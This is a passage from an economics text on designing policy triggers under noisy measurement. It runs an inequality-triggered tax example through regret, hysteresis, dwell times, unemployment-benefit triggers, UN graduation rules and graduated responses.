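People who disagree about the tax may also disagree about which true values are likely. They can do without a prior by limiting regret, the gap between the result of a decision and the best result achievable by someone who knew the true value. For a choice between two actions, Dominitz and Manski define regret as the probability of choosing the wrong one multiplied by the resulting loss. A minimax-regret rule minimizes the largest regret over all possible true values.

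With fixed costs, regret is largest for true values right next to the threshold, where mistakes are most likely. There it approaches $F \times P(\text{act})$ on one side and $M \times P(\text{not act})$ on the other. Raising the cutoff lowers the first and raises the second, so the best cutoff makes them equal:

$$F\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{c-T}{\sigma}\right)\right] = M\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{c-T}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \text{so} \qquad c = T + z\,\sigma$$

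The Bayesian rule with a flat prior gives the same cutoff, which is 0.40 if the two mistakes are equally bad and 0.393 if a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm.

If the loss from a mistake is proportional to the true value's distance from the threshold, at the same rate on both sides, the best cutoff is again 0.40. The largest regret then occurs at true values of 0.3925 and 0.4075, which are far enough from the threshold for a mistake to matter but close enough for mistakes to be frequent. This regret is 0.0017, the same as the loss from a mistake that is sure to happen when the true Gini is 0.0017 from the threshold. The largest regret under the 95 percent rule is 0.0084, about five times as much, and occurs at a true value of 0.4145.

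If the prior is right, ignoring it and using a cutoff of 0.40 leads to 96 mistakes per 1,000 readings, compared with 86 for a cutoff of 0.405. But if true values centre on 0.42, the cutoff of 0.405 leads to about 130 mistakes, while 0.40 still leads to 96. Designers who are unsure of the prior may reasonably choose 0.40, accepting 10 more mistakes in the first case to avoid about 34 more in the second.

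Comparing the estimate with the threshold as if it were the true value is a plug-in rule, which Manski prefers to call "as-if optimization". The rule happened to do well in these calculations, but it has no general justification. As *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) points out, the usual defence is that the estimate converges on the truth as the sample grows, but this does not show that decisions based on a sample of ordinary size are good. *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024) makes a related criticism of machine learning, where researchers usually judge a predictor by its accuracy on test data and ignore the harm its errors do to the people affected.

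Dominitz and Manski are most concerned about plug-in rules built on a wrong model, because their largest regret can stay well above zero even with unlimited data. Adjusting the cutoff sometimes fixes most of the problem, at least when the designer knows that the risk never falls as the observed characteristic rises. They also find that a smaller sample can occasionally do better than a huge one. In the missing millionaire example, the true value is 0.41 and the bias is −0.013, so a survey without random error would always report 0.397 and never trigger the rule. With a standard error of 0.01, noise pushes the estimate back to the correct side of the cutoff in 38 percent of years.

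Sometimes the data can only place the bias within a range. Suppose a very large survey gives 0.395 and the missing rich households could add anything from 0 to 0.013, so the true value is between 0.395 and 0.408. If losses are proportional to the distance from the 0.40 threshold, acting could be wrong by at most 0.005 and not acting by at most 0.008. Acting therefore has the smaller maximum regret, even though the estimate is below the threshold. In practice, the ends of the range are estimates too, and *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified* (2022) shows that treating them as exact can be suboptimal. In one application, the plug-in rule, which treats them as exact, left a group of young men untreated when the optimal decision was to treat them.

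### How plug-in rules overreact

A threshold rule takes an action of fixed size, so an error in the Gini estimate can change whether the action is taken but not how large it is. Someone still has to choose that size, and a plug-in calculation can give a badly wrong answer. *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics* (Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf, 2026) studies a policy-maker who wants to move an outcome by a given amount but has only a noisy estimate of how strongly the policy affects it. The loss is the squared distance from the target.

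Suppose a government wants to lower the Gini index by 0.01. It estimates that each percentage point on the top tax rate lowers the index by 0.001, with a standard error of 0.001. The plug-in rule divides 0.01 by 0.001, which gives an increase of 10 points. If the estimate had been 0.0002, which is within one standard error of 0.001, the increase would have been 50 points. A smaller estimated effect leads to a larger tax increase, so the rule overreacts when the data contain the least information.

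In the paper's simplest model, with one target and one policy instrument, this makes the average loss over repeated samples infinite unless the policy has no effect. When the true effect is as large as one standard error, in 30.9 percent of samples the plug-in action leaves the outcome further from the target than doing nothing would. In the tax example, this happens when the estimate has the wrong sign and the government cuts the tax, or when the estimate is so small that the tax rise overshoots the target by more than the original gap.

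The remedy that Montiel Olea and colleagues recommend goes back to work by Fisher in 1962 and Brainard in 1967. Let $y$ be the desired change, $\theta$ the true effect per unit of policy and $a$ the size of the action. The expected loss is $E(y - \theta a)^2$, and it is smallest when $a = y\,E(\theta)/E(\theta^2)$. With an estimate $X$, a standard error $\sigma_X$ and a flat prior, $E(\theta) = X$ and $E(\theta^2) = X^2 + \sigma_X^2$, so

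$$a = \frac{y\,X}{X^2+\sigma_X^2}$$

The standard error in the denominator keeps the action from growing without limit. In the tax example, this "cautious rule" raises the rate by 5 points when the estimated effect is 0.001 and by about 2 points when it is 0.0002. With a standard error of this size, the increase can never exceed 5 points. When the estimate is precise, the cautious rule gives nearly the same answer as the plug-in rule. The mean alone does not determine the best action here, because the squared loss penalises overshooting heavily.

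Doing nothing minimizes the worst-case loss, and with two or more targets it is the only rule that does. A tax rise might lower inequality but raise unemployment by an equally harmful amount, in which case any response to noisy data adds to the loss. With several instruments as well as several targets, doing nothing is also the only minimax-regret rule. Montiel Olea and colleagues still consider it too cautious, because it means ignoring even very strong evidence. With one instrument and at least two targets, the worst-case loss under the cautious rule is at most 10.4 percent higher than under doing nothing. That figure relies partly on numerical searches, and the bound Montiel Olea and colleagues prove is 16.9 percent. The cautious rule seems a sensible default for choosing the size of a tax rise, although its guarantee assumes that the estimated effect is unbiased.

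### Whether a larger survey is worth its price

The costs of the two mistakes also help determine the value of information, which is the expected loss with the current data minus the expected loss with better data. Suppose each mistake in the running example costs 100 million dollars. With no survey, the government would never act, because the prior probability of a true value above 0.40 is 15.9 percent. Its expected loss would be 15.9 million dollars a year. The current survey, used with the equal-cost cutoff of 0.405, reduces this to 8.6 million.

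Quadrupling the sample halves the standard error to 0.005. The best cutoff becomes 0.401, mistakes fall from 86 to 47 per 1,000 readings, and the expected loss falls by another 3.9 million. The larger survey is worth buying for this rule if it costs less than an extra 3.9 million a year. Even a perfect survey would be worth at most 8.6 million more than the current one.

A repeat survey in a single year may be better value, because the government can decide whether to run it after seeing the first result. If the first estimate is 0.405, acting and not acting are equally likely to be wrong. A second independent survey of the same size lowers the chance of a mistake from 50 to 27 percent, so it is worth 23 million. After an estimate of 0.42, a second survey would rarely change the decision and is worth only about half a million. The middle zone of a three-zone rule should therefore cover the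 readings for which another measurement is worth more than it costs.

Health researchers do similar calculations. In an example from *Practical metrics for establishing the health benefits of research*, a programme is expected to save 1,868 years of healthy life but to use resources that would have saved 1,500 elsewhere. Research might show that the programme works too poorly to justify using those resources, and being able to reject it in that case would save 59 healthy years on average. At the prices assumed, a funder should pay at most 17,800 dollars for the study. The programme's benefit is large and uncertain, but the uncertainty is unlikely to change the decision.

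Collecting better data takes time, and the delay can harm people. In *Putting the substance in substantial evidence*, a two-year study of a new treatment gives later patients 435.5 more years of good health, while the delay deprives earlier patients of 127.4. Waiting is therefore worthwhile overall, although it leaves the earlier patients worse off.

### When the threshold is uncertain too

The calculations have treated 0.40 as exact, although serious proposals range from 0.25 to above 0.50. If there is a true level at which inequality starts to do harm, and nobody knows it exactly, the designer can give it a distribution as well. Suppose it is normal with a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of $\sigma_T$, independent of the errors in the survey. The probability that the true value exceeds the threshold becomes

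$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m-0.40}{\sqrt{s^2+\sigma_T^2}}\right)$$

where $s = 0.0089$ is the posterior standard deviation of the Gini. With equal costs the cutoff stays at 0.405, because the threshold is as likely to be too low as too high. With unequal costs, the cutoffs move further apart.

| Standard deviation of the threshold | Cutoff if a miss costs three times as much | Cutoff if a false trigger costs three times as much |
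|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3975 | 0.4125 |
| 0.01 | 0.394 | 0.416 |
| 0.05 | 0.362 | 0.448 |

In the last row, measurement error accounts for only about 3 percent of the combined variance, so a larger survey would hardly improve the decision. The money would be better spent studying how inequality affects health or crime.

Health services face this problem with their threshold, which is meant to show how much health the same money would produce elsewhere. *Health Opportunity Costs* summarises English research that compared spending and death rates across 152 local health authorities. That research could identify an effect on mortality in only 11 of 23 disease areas, so the overall figure remained uncertain. The later study used expert judgements to quantify that uncertainty.

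Longford, in *On the failures of the null-hypothesis test*, asks the parties for plausible ranges for the threshold and the cost ratio instead of distributions. The analyst solves the problem for the four combinations of extreme values. If all four favour the same action, the disagreement doesn't matter. Otherwise there is an "impasse", and the parties have to narrow their ranges. Suppose they agree that the threshold is between 0.39 and 0.41 and that a miss is one to three times as costly as a false trigger. With a flat prior, the government should act on any estimate above 0.410 and not on any below 0.383. Estimates in between require more discussion, because a larger sample of households would not settle the parties' disagreement about the ranges.

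### The political choice inside the probability

One objection to these methods is that they turn a political dispute into a technical one. The two mistakes harm different people, high earners in one case and those hurt by inequality in the other, and no survey can establish how much weight each group should get. Treating the threshold as uncertain raises the same problem. Half of a parliament might want to act at 0.30 and the other half at 0.50, even if all the members agree on the facts. Using a distribution centred on 0.40 would treat their disagreement as ignorance and produce a rule that neither half supports.

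A partial answer is that every cutoff already contains such a choice. With the prior used here, the plain rule treats a miss as twice as bad as a false trigger, and the 95 percent rule treats a false trigger as 5.5 times as bad as a miss. Longford makes the same point about hypothesis tests, which reflect priorities that nobody has stated or checked for suitability to the problem. Critics of a rule can dispute a published ratio of 3 to 1 more easily than a confidence level that sounds scientific.

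Publishing the ratio helps only if officials cannot choose it after seeing the data. An estimate of 0.402 gives a 39 percent chance that the true value is above the threshold, so the rule triggers the tax if a miss is considered more than about 1.5 times as bad as a false trigger. An official could then get the tax by choosing a ratio of 2 to 1 or avoid it by choosing 1 to 1, and either choice would sound reasonable. Longford therefore prefers to obtain these judgements when a study is designed, before anyone has seen its results.

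The prior needs the same protection, because changing its standard deviation from 0.01 to 0.02 moves the cutoff by 0.015, and few legislators would notice. A law could state the threshold and the cost ratio, and require the statistical office to publish its prior and standard error before each survey. But legislators may find it easier to agree on a cutoff of 0.405 than on the ratio used to set it, because they can support the same number for different reasons.

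## Preventing repeated switching near the threshold

Even with a well-chosen cutoff, an index can stay close to it for years, and the action may switch on and off many times. Each switch disrupts the people affected. When a tax changes, for example, employers have to adjust withholding and taxpayers have to revise their plans. Repeated switching can come from noise in the estimate or from feedback, where the action itself moves the index. A remedy for noise may not prevent switching caused by feedback.

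### Noise and feedback

Suppose the true Gini in the running example stays at exactly 0.40, so each year's estimate is equally likely to be above or below the cutoff. The rule changes state whenever two successive estimates are on different sides, which happens in half of all years. More generally, if the rule acts with probability $p$ in a given year and the errors are independent, it changes state with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 27 percent for a true value of 0.39 and 4 percent for 0.38.

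Feedback causes switching even without noise. Suppose the office measures the Gini index perfectly, and the index is 0.41 without the higher tax rate and 0.39 with it. The first reading of 0.41 triggers the higher rate. The next reading is 0.39, so the government ends the higher rate, although inequality fell only because of it. The index returns to 0.41 and the cycle starts again. With the usual standard error of 0.01, the higher rate starts or ends in 84 percent of years. Independent noise alone can't cause switching in more than 50 percent of years on average over the long run, so a long record of more frequent switching is a sign of feedback.

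One remedy is to switch the tax off at a lower value than the one that switches it on. Let $H$ be the value above which the tax goes on, $L$ the value below which it goes off, and $d$ the amount by which the tax lowers the index. If the index would be $U$ without the tax, the cycle requires

$$U > H \quad \text{and} \quad U - d < L$$

Both conditions can hold only if $d$ is larger than $H - L$, so a gap at least as wide as the effect of the tax prevents the cycle. With an effect of 0.02, switching on at 0.41 and off at 0.39 is just enough if the estimate is exact. If the estimate is noisy, the gap must be wider, because only the part that exceeds the effect of the tax protects against noise. If $U$ is 0.41, the index equals the switching limit in both states, and the rule still changes state in half of all years with these limits. Switching on at 0.42 and off at 0.38 reduces this to 16 percent.

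The wider gap also means that the government ends the tax when inequality would stay below the threshold without it, since an index of 0.38 with the tax corresponds to 0.40 without it.

The other remedy is to use an index that the action does not affect. A before-tax Gini barely responds to the tax, so it is useful for deciding whether to keep the tax, though it is a poor measure of whether the tax works. The government could also keep an after-tax index but calculate it as if the tax increase had never happened. The Census Bureau already calculates each household's taxes from the tax rules, so it could apply the old rates. The tax could still affect either index if high earners respond by earning less or reporting less of their income.

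Averaging does not stop the repeated switching. If the rule uses the mean of the last three years, the tax in this example is on for two years and off for two years, indefinitely.

### Separate values for switching on and off

The standard example of hysteresis in electronics is the Schmitt trigger, which Otto Schmitt described in 1938. The circuit turns a noisy voltage into a clean on-off signal by switching on at one voltage and off at a lower one. Between those voltages, it keeps its current state, much as a thermostat does between two temperatures.

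Engineers still use the same design. Herrera-Marín (2026), in *Quenched Amplification and Tail Shaping in Networked Systems*, simulates a network in which stress builds up and occasionally causes a large burst. A controller intervenes when either of two warning indicators passes its upper threshold, and relaxes only when both are below their lower thresholds. It must also wait a minimum time between changes, which limits the number of interventions in a given period.

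For the Gini rule, suppose the tax goes on when the estimate is above 0.41 and off when it is below 0.39. If the true value is 0.40, a switch in either direction requires the estimate to be off by more than one standard error, which happens in 16 percent of years. If the thresholds are 0.42 and 0.38 instead, the estimate must be off by more than two standard errors, which happens in 2 percent of years.

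Raising the threshold for switching the tax on delays the response when inequality rises. If inequality jumps to 0.42 while the tax is off, the plain rule takes 1.0 years on average to respond, counting the first reading as one year. The rule that switches on at 0.41 takes 1.2 years, and the one that switches on at 0.42 takes 2.0. Smaller rises lead to longer delays. For the same three rules, the average waits are 1.2, 2.0 and 6.3 years after a rise to 0.41, and 1.4, 3.2 and 15 years after a rise to 0.405.

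Hysteresis also makes the outcome depend on history. Suppose two regions both have a true value of 0.40, but inequality used to be 0.44 in one and 0.36 in the other. With the wider gap, the first region would probably still have the tax and the second would not, and noise would take an average of 44 years to switch the tax on or off in either. The government would need to justify treating two regions with equal inequality differently, and the only good reason is the cost of switching.

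The three-zone rule described earlier becomes a hysteresis rule if the government leaves the tax unchanged while a reading is unclear. Its values of 0.4165 and 0.3835 would limit switching to 5 percent of years when inequality is at 0.40. A designer who has worked out a cutoff such as 0.405 from the harm each mistake would cause could place the two values on either side of it, for example at 0.415 and 0.395.

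### Dwell times, averages and repeated readings

A minimum dwell time limits switching directly by requiring each state to last a set period. With a three-year minimum, the tax can switch on or off at most once every three years, however much the estimates fluctuate. But each false trigger then also lasts at least three years. With a true value of 0.39, a three-year dwell time raises the share of years in which the tax is wrongly on from 16 to 28 percent.

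Averages and repeated readings reduce the noise instead. The table compares them with the other rules, assuming independent errors. For the last column, the true value stayed at 0.38 before jumping to 0.42, and the rule was off and free to switch.

| Rule | Years with a change of state, true value 0.40 | Years wrongly on, true value 0.39 | Mean wait after a jump to 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rule | 50% | 16% | 1.0 years |
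| Plain rule with a three-year dwell time | 25% | 28% | 1.0 years |
| On above 0.41, off below 0.39 | 16% | 4.4% | 1.2 years |
| On above 0.42, off below 0.38 | 2% | 0.8% | 2.0 years |
| Three-year average above 0.40 | 27% | 4.2% | 2.0 years |
| Last two readings both above 0.40 | 25% | 2.5% | 2.0 years |

A three-year average has a standard error of 0.0058, so a true value of 0.39 is 1.73 standard errors below the cutoff and causes a false trigger 4.2 percent of the time. Requiring two consecutive readings above 0.40 instead gives a false trigger rate of $0.159^2$, or 2.5 percent, but partly because the rule acts less often. At a true value of 0.41, the two-reading rule fails to act in 29 percent of years, compared with 4.2 percent for the average.

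In this table, the narrower hysteresis rule has about the same share of false years as the three-year average, switches less often and responds sooner to a large jump. But the average is easier to explain to the public, and it treats regions with the same recent figures alike.

Correlated errors weaken both the average and the two-reading rule. A survey that returns to the same households could have errors with a correlation of 0.5 between any two years. At a true value of 0.39, the average would then give a false trigger in 11 percent of years and the two-reading rule in 6.2 percent. If the error were the same every year, both figures would be 15.9 percent, as under the plain rule. A designer should ask how many households are new each year before relying on either method.

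A weighted average can respond faster than a simple average. Suppose each year's figure is half the latest estimate and half the previous year's figure. The false trigger rate at 0.39 is still 4.2 percent, and the mean wait after the jump to 0.42 falls from 2.0 to 1.5 years. But when the true value is 0.40, the rule changes state in 33 percent of years, compared with 27 percent for the simple average.

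### Why exact data would still call for a gap

The cost of switching is another reason, besides noise, to separate the two values. In 1989 the economist Avinash Dixit studied a firm that pays a fixed cost to enter a market and another to leave it. The price changes unpredictably, following a random walk, but the firm always knows the current price exactly. Dixit showed that the firm should enter only when the price is well above its running costs, leave only when the price is well below them, and otherwise carry on as before. The entry price must be higher than running costs plus interest on the entry cost, because the price may soon fall again. In his numerical examples, even small entry and exit costs produced a wide gap between the entry and exit prices.

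His method also works for the tax. Suppose the government knows the true Gini, which follows a random walk with a yearly standard deviation of $s$. The net benefit of the tax each year is $v(G - 0.40)$, and each switch costs $K$. Ignoring interest, the best values for switching are $0.40 + h$ and $0.40 - h$, where

$$h = \left(\frac{3Ks^2}{2v}\right)^{1/3}$$

If a switch costs as much as one year with the wrong tax rate when inequality is 0.02 from the threshold, then $K/v = 0.02$. With $s = 0.01$, $h$ is about 0.014, so the government should switch on at 0.414 and off at 0.386, even with perfect measurements. If inequality instead stayed at its new level after a change, an interest rate of 5 percent would justify a distance of only 0.001. Nearly all of the gap between the two switching points therefore comes from the chance that inequality will soon move back.

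Because of the cube root, a switching cost one eighth as large only halves the distance, to 0.007. The formula assumes a random walk. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis*, a paper that allows for a much wider range of processes, finds that the gap still tends to widen as the cost of entry rises, but that the effect of volatility depends on the process.

A government that improves its survey could therefore narrow the gap, but shouldn't close it.

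### How Extended Benefits switch on and off

The American Extended Benefits programme, which provides extra weeks of unemployment benefits, uses averages and a dwell time but no gap. Its main trigger is the insured unemployment rate, the share of covered workers who are claiming regular benefits. According to the Hawaii Department of Labor, a state must switch the programme on when this rate averages at least 5 percent over 13 weeks and is at least 120 percent of its average in the same weeks of the previous two years. The programme switches off when either condition fails, so the 5 percent threshold is the same for switching on and off.

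The dwell time is the 13-week minimum mentioned earlier, and changes also take effect with a lag. According to FindLaw's *Extended Benefit Periods* (2025), benefits start in the third calendar week after the week that triggers them and end with the third week after the first "off" week, unless another indicator keeps them on. States can add a second trigger based on a three-month average of the total unemployment rate, which comes from a household survey. This trigger provides 13 extra weeks of benefits at 6.5 percent and 20 at 8 percent.

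Since 1980 the insured rate has left out people who receive benefits from an extension programme, so a programme can lower the rate that keeps it running. *Why Extended UI Benefits were Turned Off Prematurely* (Bell, Hedin and colleagues, 2021) shows how this happened in Minnesota during the pandemic. The state's programme began in May 2020, after the insured rate had passed 5 percent. As people used up their regular benefits and moved to extensions, they were no longer counted, and the rate fell to 4.80 percent by December. The programme ended that month, when 25,302 people were receiving its benefits. The rate would have been 7.41 percent and rising if it had included everyone on an extension.

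By late March 2021, the programme had ended early in this way in 32 states and territories. At least 314,841 people had used it there, but Bell and colleagues do not know how many of them ran out of all benefits, because Congress had created another extension for the pandemic. Workers usually moved to that extension first, which removed them from the insured rate and added to the feedback. A gap between the on and off values would have delayed the problem, but in a long enough recession, enough people would have moved to extensions to push the rate below the off value, however wide the gap.

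Bell and colleagues' alternative rate counts people on extended benefits, which would keep extensions from switching off too early. But it would introduce a milder feedback in the opposite direction, because longer benefits would keep people in the count whose benefits would otherwise have run out. The total unemployment rate avoids both problems because it counts jobless people whether or not they receive benefits, and the best estimate is that extensions raise it only slightly. However, sampling error in the state surveys used to measure it has already caused wrong benefit lengths.

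Comparing the rate with earlier years can also end an extension early, for a different reason. California's extension began in March 2009, when total unemployment was 9.7 percent. It ended in May 2012, when unemployment was 10.9 percent, because the rate was no longer high enough relative to previous years. Nearly 100,000 people lost these benefits. A rule that requires the index to keep rising will withdraw the action when a bad situation lasts, and neither averaging nor a dwell time can prevent that.

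A dwell time also does not prevent switching caused by changes in the law. Ryan (2023), in *Discretionary Extensions to Unemployment-Insurance Compensation and Some Potential Costs*, notes that California's extended benefits were off in late June 2010 and on again by 25 July. The interruption was much shorter than 13 weeks. Legislation is a more likely cause than a noisy estimate, because Congress let its separate emergency programme lapse and then renewed it during the same period.

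Such changes make it hard for workers to know how long they can afford to look for a suitable job. In Ryan's model, a worker who underestimates the chance of an extension accepts job offers that are too low. The losses in his numerical example are small, but he offers it as an illustration, not a definitive measurement. The model also assumes workers are indifferent to risk, so it probably understates the harm to people without savings.

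### Simulated triggers for unemployment benefits

Chodorow-Reich, Ganong and Gruber, in *Should We Have Automatic Triggers for Unemployment Benefit Duration*, compared 18 possible replacements for the current system. They simulated the work histories of individuals in each state and applied each design to the years 2001 to 2015, which included two recessions. The simplest design added 26 weeks of benefits whenever state unemployment was above 6.5 percent. Others had three or four steps, with up to 52 extra weeks above 8.5 percent. In every design, each step switched on and off at the same value.

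Some designs also tried to reduce delay with a version of the Sahm rule, which reacts to a rise in unemployment before the level is high. The national rate did not reach 6.5 percent until October 2008, ten months into the Great Recession. When applied to each state's own unemployment rate, the rule often fired even though unemployment then stayed flat or fell, partly because the real-time state figures were wrong. After it fired on the national rate, state unemployment never fell over the next six months, and it rose by at least one percentage point in about half of the cases. The national trigger missed few of the steep rises that the state triggers caught. Pooling data across states can therefore reduce noise without the delay of averaging over time, at least when recessions hit most states together.

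Early triggers had a drawback. In every design, adding the Sahm rule meant workers received extended benefits when jobs were easier to find on average, because the rule can trigger benefits while unemployment is still low.

The study also varied what happens to people when a trigger switches off. For example, if a worker has used 6 of 26 extra weeks of benefits when unemployment falls below 6.5 percent, a "hard landing" ends the other 20 weeks immediately, while a "soft landing" lets the worker keep some or all of them. A soft landing makes a mistaken switch less harmful, though it doesn't reduce the number of switches. It would suit any rule that triggers payments people have planned around.

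On the main measure, Congress did better than the simulated automatic triggers. For the same total cost, the benefit extensions it passed in past recessions went to workers in weaker labour markets. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues caution that this does not guarantee similar results in future, and Congress also changed benefits abruptly. Emergency benefits lapsed seven times between 2002 and 2012, and in January 2014 the maximum extension fell from 67 weeks to zero. A fixed rule with a dwell time and a soft landing would have avoided such a sudden cut.

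### Joining and leaving the UN's list of poorest countries

The United Nations uses separate entry and exit values for its category of least developed countries, which brings trade preferences and other support. A committee of experts reviews the list every three years using income per person, an index of health and education, and an index of economic and environmental vulnerability. UN DESA (2025), the UN's economic and social department, gives these values for the 2024 review:

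| | To join | To leave ("graduate") |
|---|---|---|
| Income per person | $1,088 or below | $1,306 or above |
| Human Assets Index | 60 or below | 66 or above |
| Economic and Environmental Vulnerability Index | 36 or above | 32 or below |
| Criteria a country must meet | All three | Any two |
| Number of reviews | One | Two in a row |

A country can also leave on income alone if its income is at least twice the usual graduation level, or $2,612 at 2024 values, at two consecutive reviews.

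The rule combines most of the methods described so far. IISD, a research institute, explains that the income criterion uses a three-year average and that the graduation value is 20 percent above the entry value. If a country's income were halfway between the two, at $1,197, an error would have to exceed 9 percent to move the measured figure past either value. A single unusual year is unlikely to make a country leave and then return, because the country would have to pass two criteria at two reviews and later fail all three.

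The gap also protects against switching caused by the programme itself. With a single threshold, a country could return to the list if the programme's support had raised its income and ending that support lowered it again. With separate thresholds, the country would return only if its income fell 17 percent below the graduation level and the other two criteria worsened as well.

This caution favours countries already on the list. Since graduation needs two reviews in a row, a country that has clearly outgrown the category stays on the list for at least three more years. A country with an income of $1,200 gets support if it joined long ago, but another country with the same income can't join now. This difference is deliberate, because losing support too early can undo progress, while keeping it a few years too long mostly costs money.

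According to the UN's *Graduation from the LDC category*, the committee considers information specific to each country and the views of its government as well as the numbers. After a review in 2020, the committee added a guard band for countries whose development is very uneven. UN DESA (2025) reports that such a country now has to pass its two criteria by a sufficiently large margin.

### How guaranteed grants turn noise into a ratchet

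Legislators often limit sudden losses by guaranteeing each area a share of its previous grant, which American funding laws call a hold-harmless provision. Like hysteresis, it makes the grant depend on past readings, but it restricts only decreases. Zaslavsky and Schirm found in simulations that such a guarantee makes grants rise over time even when need does not. As the National Research Council explains, an estimate that is too high by chance raises the grant, and the guarantee then keeps it from falling back.

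Suppose an area's true need is constant and would justify a grant of 100. The grant equals the latest estimate, but the law guarantees at least the previous year's grant. Each year's grant is then the highest estimate so far. If the standard error is 10, the average grant after ten years is 115. For a small area with a standard error of 30, it is 146. A guarantee of 90 percent of the previous year's grant raises grants much less, and the average settles at about 102 in the first area and 117 in the second. Under both guarantees, the area with the larger standard error gains more, as in Zaslavsky and Schirm's simulations.

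Averaging reduces the ratchet because it removes some of the high estimates before the guarantee can lock them in. If each grant is based on a three-year average, then after ten years under the full guarantee, the area with a standard error of 10 receives less than 109 and the area with a standard error of 30 receives less than 127. Zaslavsky and Schirm found that averages could protect areas from sudden drops at least as well as a guarantee does. Averages lag behind when need is rising or falling, but giving more weight to recent years reduces the lag.

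When the budget is fixed, a ratchet that protects current recipients leaves less money for others. The more frequent poverty estimates that replaced the census figures for Title I should have directed money to the districts that needed it most. But from 1998 to 2001 Congress guaranteed districts their full previous grants and added little new money, so the better estimates had little effect. In the 2000–2001 school year, 23 districts that had newly qualified for concentration grants received nothing, because the guarantees had used up the budget.

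Averaging does not always make a measure stable enough. The State Children's Health Insurance Program based its grants on three-year averages of survey estimates, but the averages still varied widely because many states' samples included too few children from the narrow group being measured. The government therefore also guaranteed each state at least 90 percent of its previous share.

Some programmes never switch off. Under the Ryan White Care Act, a metropolitan area qualified for emergency HIV grants if it had at least 500,000 people and more than 2,000 reported AIDS cases over five years, and it then remained eligible permanently. Counts of reported cases are less noisy than estimates from a sample survey, so few areas are likely to have qualified by chance. A permanent tax based on the running example would be much riskier, because with a true value of 0.39, a false trigger within ten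 years is very likely, and the tax would then never end.

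## Choosing between a threshold and a graduated response

With guard bands, dwell times, or separate on and off values, an action is still taken either in full or not at all. But many actions can be scaled. A top tax rate can rise by 3 points instead of 10, and benefits can be extended by a few weeks instead of half a year. If the size of the action varies gradually with the index, a small error in the estimate causes only a small error in the action.

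### A jump and a slope compared

Suppose the full-size action in the running example is a 10-point rise in the top tax rate. The plain rule adds all 10 points when the estimate is above 0.40. A sloped rule adds nothing up to 0.38, then 2.5 points for every 0.01, and reaches the full 10 points at 0.42. The fraction of the full tax rise is

$$a = \min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{\hat{G}-0.38}{0.04}\right)\right)$$

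The table gives the average tax rise under each rule, in percentage points, with its standard deviation from year to year in brackets.

| True Gini | Jump at 0.40 | Slope from 0.38 to 0.42 | Slope without measurement error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 0.2 (1.5) | 1.0 (1.5) | 0 |
| 0.39 | 1.6 (3.7) | 2.7 (2.2) | 2.5 |
| 0.40 | 5.0 (5.0) | 5.0 (2.4) | 5.0 |
| 0.41 | 8.4 (3.7) | 7.3 (2.2) | 7.5 |
| 0.42 | 9.8 (1.5) | 9.0 (1.5) | 10 |

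At a true value of 0.40, error moves the tax by half its full size under the jump and by about a quarter under the slope. In the middle of a slope, the standard deviation of the tax, as a share of the full tax, is roughly the standard error divided by the slope's width, so doubling the width would halve it. The slope has no advantage at its two ends. When the true value is 0.38, the slope adds a point of tax on average although it should add none, because errors can only push the tax up.

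A slope also reduces the effect of a lasting bias but does not remove it. If the true value is 0.41 and the missing millionaire biases the measure by −0.013, the average tax rise drops from 8.4 to 3.8 points under the jump and from 7.3 to 4.3 points under the slope.

The slope helps more with feedback. In the earlier cycle, the full tax lowers the index from 0.41 to 0.39. If a partial tax has a proportional effect, the slope first adds 7.5 points, which lowers the index to 0.395. The increase drops to 3.75 points at the next reading and goes back up to 5.6 at the one after, and the swings shrink until the increase settles at 5 points and the index at 0.40. They shrink because the full tax lowers the index by 0.02, which is less than the slope's width of 0.04. If the slope were narrower than 0.02, the swings would grow until the tax hit one of its limits.

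However, a sloped tax changes almost every year, and employers have to adjust withholding each time. The changes are smaller, averaging 2.7 points a year at a true value of 0.40, compared with 5 under the plain rule. A compromise is to use four steps of 2.5 points each, at 0.385, 0.395, 0.405 and 0.415. The rate's standard deviation is then 2.5 points, almost the same as on the slope, and the rate doesn't change in 27 percent of years. Each step is a small threshold rule, so it can have its own gap between on and off values.

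### When a jump is the better choice

The choice between a threshold and a graduated response depends on how the harm from an action grows with its size. If harm and benefit both rise in proportion to size, the government should act fully or not at all, because whenever the first percentage point of tax is worthwhile, so is the tenth. A graduated response makes sense when each extra point does more harm than the last. Economists usually assume this about taxes, whose distortions grow roughly with the square of the rate.

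For example, suppose the net benefit of a fraction $a$ of the full tax rise is proportional to

$$(m-0.38)\,a - 0.02\,a^2$$

where $m$ is the posterior mean of the Gini. The best size is then $a = (m-0.38)/0.04$, which is the slope above with the posterior mean in place of the estimate. With the prior used earlier, shrinkage makes the slope gentler, and it reaches full size only at an estimate of 0.43.

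With a fixed cost, the best rule again includes a jump. Suppose that running the tax at any rate costs a quarter of the full tax's value at a posterior mean of 0.42. Small tax rises are then not worth the overhead. The best rule leaves the tax unchanged until the posterior mean reaches 0.40, then raises it by 5 points and follows the slope from there.

A threshold suits actions that cannot be taken by degrees, such as opening a public inquiry or protecting a tenant from eviction this month. Legal clarity is another reason for a threshold, since people need to know whether a duty applies to them. This reason is weak in tax law, where taxpayers can use a published formula to work out exactly what they owe.

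One argument for a threshold is that it works better as a public commitment, because voters can more easily check whether a government acted when the measure reached 0.40 than whether it followed a formula. But graduated rules can last too. The United States has adjusted its tax brackets for inflation every year under a 1981 law, and the adjustment has survived many later tax reforms.

### Taxes that follow inequality every year

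Burman, Rohaly and Shiller (2006), in *The Rising-Tide Tax System*, cite that example in support of a rule for inequality with no threshold. Congress would choose a target distribution of after-tax income, and the Internal Revenue Service would adjust tax rates every year to meet it. The target is a Lorenz curve, which gives the share of all income that goes to the poorest 20 percent, the poorest 40 percent and so on. With 2002 as the target year, the top 1 percent would receive 11.4 percent of after-tax income in every later year. Unlike the Brandeis tax, which would have acted only above its threshold, this system would also make taxes less progressive if inequality fell. Total revenue would stay the same.

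The economists present the system as insurance. Suppose the rich and the poor each earn half of all income, and one group is about to gain 10 percent, but nobody knows which. Both groups can guarantee themselves 5 percent by agreeing beforehand to share the gain. The economists, like the proposers of the Brandeis tax, expect less resistance to a deal made in advance. They cite an experiment in which students were more willing to give up work time for a friend in a year's time than in the following week.

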